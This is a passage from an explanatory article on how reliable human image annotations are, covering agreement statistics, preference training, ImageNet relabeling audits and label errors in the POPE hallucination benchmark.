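# How reliable are human judges of what an image contains?

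## What a correct judgment of an image is, and how agreement is measured

Software that recognises or describes pictures learns mostly from human annotators, who name what an image contains, write a caption for it, or judge whether a statement about it is true. Developers train models on these answers and usually grade the models against them too. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, also depends on human judgment when annotators compare two of its answers and pick the better one. Both training and grading are therefore limited by how well people can say what is in a picture, and people's answers differ more than one might expect.

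In *Image Specificity*, Jas and Parikh (2015) collected five descriptions of each of 888 photographs. For one photograph, two people described an airport, a third wrote only that the building had a sloped roof, a fourth saw a "decadent room", and the fifth saw a "large bowling rink". Three other people rated how similar each pair of descriptions was, without seeing the photograph. The average was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of a snowy mountain scored 0.89, because all five descriptions were some version of "snowy mountain".

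The person who wrote "bowling rink" was probably wrong, since two others saw an airport. But an airport can have a sloped roof, and "decadent" is a matter of taste. The 0.11 figure reflects both mistakes and valid differences, and these have to be separated to tell whether the five people judged badly.

### Four reasons why people disagree

The simplest reason is a slip, in which the annotator misreads the question, looks at the wrong object or clicks the wrong button, and would correct the answer on a second look. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. The interviewees attributed errors mostly to tiredness and shortcuts, and less to cheating.

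Mistakes are hard to spot from the answers alone. In ManyNames, a dataset of 25,000 objects in photographs, about 35 people named each object, which was marked by a red box. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) reports that over 90% of the objects got more than one name, and the average was 5.7. Many of those names can be correct for the same object (a beagle is also a dog and an animal), but others were mistakes, and it took a second round of crowdwork to remove them. According to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), most of the mistakes came from people naming something other than the object in the box.

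Sometimes an image doesn't show enough to tell whether a label is correct. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 annotators about each of 10,668 image-label pairs and allowed "unsure" as an answer. "Unsure" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. One picture showed people in white coats with the label "physician", and another showed a festive meal with the label "Thanksgiving". Neither showed enough to confirm or rule out its label. Gala points out in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* that blur, cropping and objects in the way have the same effect, and gives the example of a photograph of a building that could be a monastery, a church, a palace or a triumphal arch. In such cases, the correct answer is that one can't tell, however carefully one looks, and annotators who can only answer "yes" or "no" have to guess.

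An unclear category can make an image hard to judge even when the picture is perfectly sharp. The *Visual Moderation* documentation from Hive, a company that sells automatic content moderation, classes water guns and obvious props as "no gun", but counts airsoft guns and models that look like real firearms as guns. Drawn guns have their own class. Plastic knives count as knives, but drawn knives do not. These definitions are decisions about what the customer wants to find, and an annotator who had not read them could disagree with every one while seeing the image correctly.

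When nobody specifies what a label covers, the annotators decide for themselves. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, Diao and Giunchiglia (2026) found four pictures labeled "Brown Bear" in Open Images, a large public dataset: an animal, a teddy bear, a stick-figure cartoon and what looks like a person in a bear costume.

The last reason is that people differ in what they think is worth mentioning. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, compared captions in 31 languages for the same 3,600 images, and checked by hand which kinds of object each image contained. About 69% of captions mentioned an animal when one was visible, compared with 11% for bags and 7% for jewelry. Mentions of the sky varied most between languages. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) found a smaller gap in a widely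 used set of English captions, where the most neglected object was mentioned about half as often as it appeared. Leaving out a visible object is not an error, but it makes a caption poor evidence that unmentioned objects are absent, and a model that treats them all as absent will learn something false.

Other researchers classify disagreement differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which deals with text annotation, sorts it by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. Harvey and colleagues list five sources, including the annotator's personal values and the annotator's identity (such as an AI system filling in a survey of human preferences). The exact number of sources matters less than the fact that they call for different remedies. Training helps against slips, a better photograph against missing evidence, and a written definition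 against an unclear category. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from a badly specified task.

A judgment of an image is correct if the visible evidence supports it under the question's definitions. "Can't tell" may be the correct answer. If the definitions are loose, more than one answer may be defensible. A description is true if the image supports everything in it, however much it leaves out. Researchers call a model's statement about an image a hallucination if the image does not support it.

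### Agreement is not correctness

In measurement theory, reliability is an instrument's consistency, and validity is its correctness against the standard one cares about. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 degrees on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4 on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If the factory had printed its scale two degrees too high, it would be just as reliable, but every reading would be wrong.

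Annotators may all make the same mistake because they misunderstand the category, share an assumption, or are misled by the same background. Statisticians call these correlated errors. Majority voting tends to cancel independent errors, but asking more people does not remove correlated ones.

Researchers usually check validity by comparing answers with the "ground truth", which in practice means the answer a dataset treats as correct. That answer is often a majority vote or one expert's opinion. Even ImageNet, for years the standard collection of labelled photographs, turned out to contain many wrong labels. Agreement is far easier to compute because it doesn't require a true answer, which largely explains its popularity. Most of the annotation managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement. Several also said that high agreement doesn't imply correctness, but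 felt they needed the number for outsiders to accept their data.

Another check is to ask the same person again later. If they change their answer, they were probably careless or undecided, but if they repeat an answer that differs from the majority's, they may have a stable view of the category. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a test.

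Researchers disagree about whether teams should try to raise agreement. Diao and Giunchiglia gave some annotators only the names of categories and others a hierarchy with visible distinguishing features (a goldfinch has a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings). With the hierarchy, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.912 to 0.974, and the time to label 50 images rose from about four minutes to five and a half. The labels became more reliable, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. The images were also clean pictures of single objects, on which agreement was already high. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in a 2015 article, quoted by Gala, that ever more precise guidelines "do eliminate disagreement but do not increase quality", because they push annotators into choices they don't believe in. Their experience was mainly with text. For images, the answer surely depends on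 why annotators disagree. A rule about toy guns makes the question clearer, but a rule that white coats mean physicians would only make annotators guess the same way.

### The statistics of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can mislead badly when one answer is rare. Suppose two judges read the same 100 model-written captions and each flags 5 as containing a hallucination, but only 2 captions are flagged by both. Their percent agreement is still 94%, mostly because there are 92 captions that neither judge flagged.

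| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 2 | 3 |
| Judge A does not flag | 3 | 92 |

Judges A and B agree on 94 of 100 captions, but 92 of those are captions neither of them flagged. Of the 8 captions that at least one judge flagged, they agree on only 2. If judge B had flagged nothing, agreement with judge A would have been higher, at 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect if each judge handed out flags at random, at their own usual rate:

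$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here both judges would flag the same caption by luck with probability 0.05 × 0.05, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95. The sum is 0.905. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The sleeping judge gets exactly 0. If each judge had flagged half of the captions and agreement had still been 94%, kappa would have been 0.88. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges gave each answer.

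Kappa is for two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, copes with missing answers, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. For two judges and a yes-or-no question this comes down to

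$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0 n_1}$$

with $n$ the total number of answers, $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of noes and yeses, and $o_{01}$ the number of items on which the judges differ. In the caption example that is $1 - 199 \times 6/(190 \times 10)$, again about 0.37. Alpha pools both judges' answers to work out chance, where kappa keeps their rates apart, and here it makes almost no difference. Krippendorff's own example has two people who agree on 6 items out of 10 and reach an alpha of only 0.095.

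Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha*, give 0.67 as the customary threshold for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. These are conventions, and Harvey and colleagues note that there is no settled threshold or even a settled choice of coefficient. Weighting disagreements is useful for images because a disagreement between "dog" and "beagle" should hardly count compared with one between "dog" and "truck". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour weighted coefficients for many tasks but warn that the resulting values are even harder to interpret.

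Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of items. For a single image one can use the entropy of its labels. If a share $p_k$ of annotators chose answer $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. With three possible answers, it can reach about 1.58 bits. Parrish and colleagues showed raters a drawing labeled "bird". Two thirds of the raters in the United States answered yes and the rest split evenly between no and unsure, which gives 1.25 bits. The raters in India all answered "unsure", which gives 0 bits even though none of them could say whether the drawing showed a bird. Raters' slips can raise entropy just as real ambiguity does, and an estimate from only a handful of raters is crude. Still, a majority vote discards the information in the spread of answers, and some researchers train models on that spread.

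### How the judgments reach a model

Human judgments influence a model directly through labels and captions. During training, the developer adjusts the model to make the annotator's answer more probable given the image. This procedure doesn't include checking whether the answer is true, so a mistake counts as much as a careful observation.

Preference training is less direct. An annotator sees an image, a question and two responses, and picks one. Harvey and colleagues count this as annotation like any other, though they add that agreement is not always meaningful where the task asks for a preference. To turn the choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$, the reward, and assumes that

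$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

A reward model is a network that learns to predict these scores. Its developer trains it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over all the pairs, where $r_w$ is the model's score for the response the annotator chose and $r_l$ is its score for the one they did not choose. It can then score responses that no person has looked at.

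In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the vision-language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the vision-language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, KL a measure of how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

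Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form, in which the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, so that term cancels. The developer can put the expression straight into the formula and minimise

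$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This raises the probability of the chosen response against the other one, starting from whatever the original model would have done.

These equations fit the reward to the annotators' choices, whether or not the captions are true. For example, captions A and B might be identical except that B adds a red umbrella in the corner, which the image doesn't contain. If 6 out of 10 annotators miss the error and prefer B for its extra detail, the fitted reward of B exceeds that of A by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. Asking a thousand more people of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Inconsistent choices instead pull the difference towards zero and leave the model with little to learn from, although enough pairs can partly make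 up for this.

In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), people preferred image descriptions that seemed more specific to them, and length did not fully explain the effect. The link was weak on one measure (choices in the two studies correlated at 0.21), so specificity is only part of what people go by. Relying on it is a problem because a made-up detail can sound as specific as a real one.

A single recorded choice also doesn't show why the annotator made it. The annotator may have noticed a false statement in the losing response, misread that response, or simply wanted a detail mentioned, such as a dog. The evidence therefore has to show whether people judge images consistently enough for a model to learn a pattern from their choices, and correctly enough that training on this pattern rewards true descriptions.

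## What checking image labels a second time has found

The most direct way to check a dataset's labels is to label the images again, more carefully, and compare the new labels with the old. Researchers have done many of these relabeling audits on ImageNet. Almost everyone uses the 2012 version, ImageNet-1k, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The labels of the official test images are not public, so researchers grade their models on the validation images, and they relabel these in most audits.

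### How each image got a single label

ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), a worker saw a picture, the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia. The worker only had to confirm that the object was there.

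Nobody chose among the 1,000 classes. An image's label is the search term that found it, confirmed by people who saw no alternative. The results can be odd, as Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show. One picture has the label "quill", which seems reasonable until one learns that "feather boa" is also a class. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse can have only one of these labels, and the search decides which. Some classes are practically the same, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". (WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses.)

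Some images went through this procedure twice by accident. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 validation images are also in the training set, identical to the pixel, and that every one has a different label there. The builders had apparently removed duplicates only within each class, so pairs with matching labels were already gone, and the 797 can't be used to estimate how often the procedure gave the same image two different labels. For 331 of these images, Vasudevan and colleagues had a list of all acceptable labels, and the training label was on the list for 219 (66%). Most of these disagreements therefore came from images with more than one correct label.

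### The audits of 2020 to 2024

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the validation set using six image classifiers, which proposed labels for each image. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further human review. This happened for about half of the set. For the other 24,889 images, five raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each proposed label, and a statistical method that estimates every rater's error rate combined their answers. The new labels, named ReaL, left 3,163 images without a label. For the rest, the original label was among the new ones 90% of the time.

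Five computer vision experts had also labeled 256 of the images. A simple majority vote of the raters found only 72% of the labels that the experts accepted, and the experts rejected 9% of the labels that the raters accepted. Judged by the experts' labels, the raters missed things much more often than they saw things that were not there.

ReaL also showed that models learn the labelers' habits. More than three quarters of the pictures labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are classes. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. The models had learned what kind of picture a search for "desktop computer" tends to return, since recognising more objects would not help them choose among labels that are all correct.

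In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten datasets, six of them made of images. An algorithm flagged items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged item with its original label and the model's label, and chose one, both or neither. Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set.

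That count includes 597 images on which most workers saw both objects, so the original label was incomplete but correct, and 598 on which no answer got a majority. On the remaining 1,721 images (3.4% of the set), most workers preferred the model's label or rejected both.

Northcutt and colleagues also give a much higher estimate, of nearly 20%. To find out what the algorithm had missed, they had experts review 1,934 images, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged ones. The resulting 20% includes images whose label was correct but incomplete. More than half of the problems in the unflagged images were again second objects that the single label left out. Counting only the images whose original label the experts rejected lowers the estimate to roughly 9%. Even the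 experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images, and they settled the others by discussion.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the 1,428 images where the workers preferred the model's label. The classifier that best matched the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, and the one that matched the original labels worst ranked first. The method may explain part of this reversal, because a model called ResNet-50 proposed the corrected labels and the new winner was its smaller relative, ResNet-18. Still, the result fits the desktop computer example in ReaL. A classifier that predicts ImageNet's labels very well has also learned to predict some of the mistakes in them.

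"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" (Vasudevan et al., 2022) examined 676 apparent mistakes by one of the best classifiers of that year. The classifier had made them on 20,000 validation images for which an earlier team had already listed several acceptable labels. A panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 and decided that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or debatable or because the original label was faulty. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" and that the model classified as a bagel.

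The panel examined images far more thoroughly than any paid annotator could. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and license plate design. In a fair number of cases, one panelist changed the outcome by noticing evidence that the other four had overlooked. But this kind of review only covers images where a model's prediction differs from the label, so it misses any wrong label that every model repeats.

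Animals are especially hard to label correctly. According to Kisel and colleagues (2024), Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that a substantial proportion of the labels in ImageNet's wildlife classes were wrong. Kisel and colleagues also asked an expert to relabel the validation images for four classes from the weasel family, with 50 images in each class. The original label was correct for 34 of the images labelled mink, 22 of those labelled weasel, 16 of those labelled polecat and 1 of those labelled black-footed ferret. Forty of the images labelled black-footed ferret showed domestic ferrets.

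A comparison of the earlier audits showed that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one of them. All the audits that checked a shared image gave it identical labels in only about 58% of these cases, or 33% of the full set. Some of the disagreement comes from the audits' different rules, since an audit that looks for second objects will often contradict one that doesn't. Where the audits did agree, the original label was correct for almost 94% of the images.

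### ReImageNet

The same group, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, then relabeled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents the result, called ReImageNet. This is the most thorough audit of ImageNet so far.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, instead of using crowd workers. The annotators were not specialists across the whole subject matter, though some knew a lot about geology, dogs or cars. They worked on groups of related classes so that they did not have to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labeling anything in a group, they looked through its pictures, read up on how to tell the classes apart and wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table. In the original procedure, by contrast, workers started from a name and a dictionary definition.

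The annotators then drew a box around each object in each image and named it. The screen showed 20 labels suggested by OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, along with example pictures for each label. A second model suggested up to five boxes. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and could mark an object as "not sure". The organisers occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to compare their work.

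Volkov and colleagues expected training and clear guidelines to be enough, and admit that they were wrong. Annotators were first told to label every visible object, so they looked for things a few dozen pixels across, such as a sock near a fountain or the wheel of a minivan in a picture of a balloon. How many labels an image got depended on how hard they looked. Halfway through, the organisers told annotators to label only what a person notices straight away. They also added tags to deal with other recurring questions. A toy gun, for instance, gets the same label as a real one plus a tag for imitations, whereas Hive's moderation rules put it under "no gun". When the paper came out, a second pass to apply the final rules to every image was still under way.

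These are the results for the 50,000 images:

| New labels for the image | Original label is among them | Original label is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images are multilabel, and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The 12% includes the 3.8%. The right-hand column of the table adds up to 6,036 images, or 12.1%, and 1,886 of these have no valid label. The other 4,150 images (8.3%) have a wrong label although a correct one was available.

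The 12% also depends on what the class names mean. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class rather than discard its pictures. One class is called "ear, spike", which in WordNet means the ear of a cereal plant, but nearly all of its pictures show corn. All 50 validation pictures of "canoe" show kayaks, which have no class of their own, so whether these pictures count as errors depends on whether the class is renamed. In a related study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) renamed a class in the weasel family from "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret". This raises the number of correct labels among the expert's 200 images from 73 to 112, with no change in how any animal was identified. Under WordNet's definitions, the error rate for the whole set would surely be higher than 12%.

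The new labels change models' scores by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gains 5.1 percentage points, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gains 0.05. Some of GPT-5.4's gain comes from easier grading, since any correct label now counts when an image has several. EVA-02 is graded the same way, but presumably it loses as much on images where it used to match a wrong label.

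### Why the audits disagree about multilabel images

Volkov and colleagues compare their rate of 33.3% with those from four earlier audits, which range from 11.0% to 21.6%. The rates probably differ because the audits asked different questions about different sets of images.

The lowest figure, 11.0%, comes from Northcutt and colleagues and represents 597 of the 5,440 flagged images. Those 597 images would be 1.2% of the full validation set. The workers also had only two labels to choose from, so they could not report a second object that fit neither label.

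ReaL gave several labels to 14.9% of all 50,000 images. Half of the images kept their single label automatically because six models agreed with it. If the models agreed on "pier" for a picture that also showed a speedboat, no rater could add the boat. Among the images raters saw, about 29% received several labels. Raters were supposed to say "yes" only if they were 95% sure, which also kept the number of labels down.

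Two other teams relabeled parts of the validation set in 2020. Shankar and colleagues had experts review the predictions of about 70 models on 20,000 images and arrived at 18.3%. Tsipras and colleagues had crowd workers check model predictions on 10,000 images and arrived at 21.6%. In both studies, people mostly judged labels that a model had already proposed.

ReImageNet's annotators could name any object they saw, and at first they were told to name all of them. One picture originally labeled "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including "desk", "space bar", "sweatshirt" and "window shade". Volkov and colleagues attribute the high rate of multilabel images to this early instruction. Another rule raised the rate a little. When one class is part of another, the image gets both labels, so a picture of an agaric is also labeled "mushroom". In 912 of the 16,666 multilabel images, all the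 labels refer to a single object.

ImageNet therefore has no single true multilabel rate. The rate was 33.3% when annotators began by listing everything, and it would probably have been lower if they had labeled only the obvious objects from the start. As with captions, a missing label is weak evidence that the object is absent, unless we know the annotators had to look for it.

### How often the corrections were wrong

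An audit's labels can be wrong too, and the Prague group tested some of theirs in the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues. The study used an earlier, partial version of the new labels, which covered 625 classes (31,250 images) and left out most wild animals because they are so hard to identify.

In this version, the annotators had replaced the original label on 2,972 images, giving one new label on 1,894 of them and several on the other 1,078. Kisel and colleagues had annotators check all 2,972 again. This time the annotators saw four answers in random order and weren't told where each came from: the original label, the first annotator's label or labels, and the predictions of two models. One of the models was GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

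The published results cover the images for which GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the first annotator's. There were about 1,520 of these, made up of 52.3% of the single-label images and 49.2% of the multilabel ones. When annotators checked these images again, they found the correction completely wrong for 50.6% of the single-label images and 8.7% of the multilabel ones. The multilabel figure is probably lower because a list of several labels is completely wrong only if every label on it is wrong.

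In numbers of images, this is about 501 single-label and 46 multilabel corrections. Together they make up 18% of the 2,972 corrections, and about 1.8% of all 31,250 images. (If the percentages applied to all 2,972 images, and not just the disputed ones, the share of the whole set would be 3.4%.)

When trained annotators with time and written definitions replaced a label they thought was wrong, the new label was also wrong in nearly a fifth of cases. The true error rate of the new labels could be well above 1.8%. Nobody rechecked the 26,933 images (86% of the total) on which the annotators had kept the original label, alone or with others, or the 1,345 they had left without any label. The results also leave out images on which GPT-4o and the first annotator agreed, although both could have made the same mistake. On the other hand, the second look was one more human judgment, made with GPT-4o's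 answer on the screen, so some of the 547 corrections judged wrong may have been right.

On the disputed images, annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time and mostly kept their existing labels otherwise. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone, and they built ReImageNet's second pass around this idea. The test supports part of that conclusion, because the model's disagreements clearly helped to find mistakes, but it doesn't show how many the annotators would have found by looking again on their own.

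### Errors in benchmarks built on old labels

Researchers often build new test sets from existing datasets, and labeling errors carry over. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six test sets that use ImageNet's classes. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and Google's SigLIP 2, and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. That answer differed from the new labels on 2% to 5% of the ImageNet images, depending on the classes, and from the official labels on 5% to 15% of the images in the six derived sets. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels. They estimate that at least 2,861 of the about 51,000 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are mislabeled.

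They call these figures lower bounds, which is true only if the two models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for drawings, since in their results both models do worse on toys and drawings than on other ImageNet images, by 2 and 4 percentage points. The comparison also uses ImageNet labels that allow several answers per image, whereas an image in a derived set may still have only one. Some supposed errors may therefore be correct labels for a different object in the picture. The derived sets very probably contain many wrong labels, but the exact numbers are uncertain.

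For vision-language models, the clearest case is POPE, a widely used test of hallucination. The model answers six questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" about each of 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which annotators were supposed to mark every object in 80 classes. Three of the questions are about objects the annotators marked, so the answer should be "yes". The other three are about objects they did not mark, so the answer should be "no", and POPE counts a "yes" as a hallucination. POPE's three versions differ only in whether the absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as a fork when there is a plate.

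Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked all of these answers. Two people looked at each photograph and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

| Answer according to POPE | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers came from confusing similar or related objects. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" answers came from things that are easy to miss, like a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases mainly depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car, and COCO's annotators had not labeled these consistently.

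COCO is wrong more often about objects it lists than about objects it leaves out. This is partly because most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any given photograph, so a randomly chosen "no" is nearly always right. In POPE's random version, 0.3% of the "no" answers were wrong. The figure was 2.6% for questions about common objects and 2.2% for questions about objects that tend to appear together, where another 7.3% were ambiguous.

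Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and graded 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second, although neither model's answers had changed. The original scores were between 86% and 90%, so small changes could reorder them, but the direction of the change was not due to chance.

The 26B model answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, and the 78B model to 44%. Judged by the original answers, the 78B model appeared to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects that were supposed to be present, and the 26B model 98. After the corrections, the counts fell to 78 and 12. In most of the 78B model's apparent misses, the object was absent or its presence was debatable. The number of false "yes" answers hardly changed, averaging about 60 for the 78B model and 215 for the 26B model across the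 three versions. With so few real misses left, these false "yes" answers determined the ranking.

The hallucination test had ranked a model first partly because it reported objects that weren't there. On roughly 140 of the 1,500 questions labeled "yes", the object wasn't in the picture, so a model was marked right for answering "yes" and wrong for answering "no".

In the random version, correcting the answers nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models. About half of the objects these models wrongly reported had therefore also been wrongly marked as present by COCO's annotators. Perhaps a scooter looks like a motorcycle to both people and models, or perhaps the models learned the mistake from training on COCO or similar data. In either case, the original answers counted the models' hallucinations as correct when the annotators had made the same mistake.

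### What a new set of labels can't settle

An audit compares one set of human judgments with another, so the newer labels can also be wrong. The later judges deserve more trust because they usually had more time, better definitions and more labels to choose from, but they can still all make the same mistake. ReImageNet's annotators all worked from one table of definitions, and Volkov and colleagues point out that a wrong definition would affect every image of its class. All seven annotators also had a European background, which may matter for a class like "abaya". Northcutt and colleagues found cases where all five workers agreed on a correction that was wrong.

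Models are another possible source of shared mistakes, because nearly every audit used them to choose which images people checked or which labels people saw. For ReaL, for example, Beyer and colleagues report that their six models proposed 97% of the labels that the experts accepted. But the experts had chosen from labels proposed by a larger group of models, so an object that none of those models suggested could not count as missing.

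A model's suggested label may also change what people think they see. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers and experts judged some of the same flagged images. The workers replaced the original label with the model's suggestion on 24.7% of them, and the experts on 17.7%. The experts more often rejected both labels (10.6% compared with 6.4%). Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known of a better label that was not on offer. Workers who spent five seconds on an image may also have chosen the more plausible of the two labels they were shown. Measuring the effect of suggestions properly would require showing some annotators a false suggestion and others none, then comparing their answers.

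Sometimes a picture doesn't show enough to determine the correct label. Volkov and colleagues describe two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. One person seems to be at a festival, so the cream is probably body paint, and the other is on a beach, so it is probably sunscreen. But the first could be sunscreen and the second body paint, so the annotators could only make an educated guess.

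In other cases the auditors relied on information from outside the image. ImageNet had a picture of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", an American species that looks almost the same to anyone but an expert. The new label is surely correct, but it is less clear that the image supports it, since the annotators needed to know where the photographer worked. This may not matter much for grading a classifier, but a vision-language model that learned from many such labels would learn to name a species with confidence when the visible evidence fits two.

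## How often independent annotators agree about the same image

In most relabeling audits, people saw the old label or a model's suggestion before they answered. To measure how much people agree on their own, several annotators must label the same image without seeing one another's answers. This multiplies the cost of labeling, and few image datasets include such independent labels. Where researchers have collected them, agreement ranges from perfect to barely above chance, even within a single study.

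### Boxes around objects

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, describe a photograph in which two annotators marked the cupboards. One drew a single box around two cupboards that the other boxed separately. Only one included a drawer. One of them mistook a window for a cupboard, and one missed a cupboard that the other had found.

Kappa and alpha can't be applied directly when two people each draw their own boxes, because both measures require a list of items that both people judged. Researchers first have to match one person's boxes with the other's before they can compare the names.

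The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose two people draw boxes of 100 by 100 pixels around a chair, and one box sits 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 9,000 of the 11,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.82. If the boxes are 20 by 20 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.33. IoU therefore tends to be lower for small objects, even when annotators draw the boxes with equal precision.

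The cupboard photograph comes from LVIS, a dataset in which annotators outlined objects from more than a thousand categories. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) sent 5,000 images through most of their annotation process twice. Within each category, they paired outlines from the two runs to maximize total overlap, then dropped pairs with an IoU below 0.5. The remaining pairs had an average IoU of 0.85. To account for unpaired outlines, they used the F1 score, which here is twice the number of remaining pairs divided by the total number of outlines in both runs. The F1 score averaged 0.87 and was perfect for about three quarters of the combinations of image and category.

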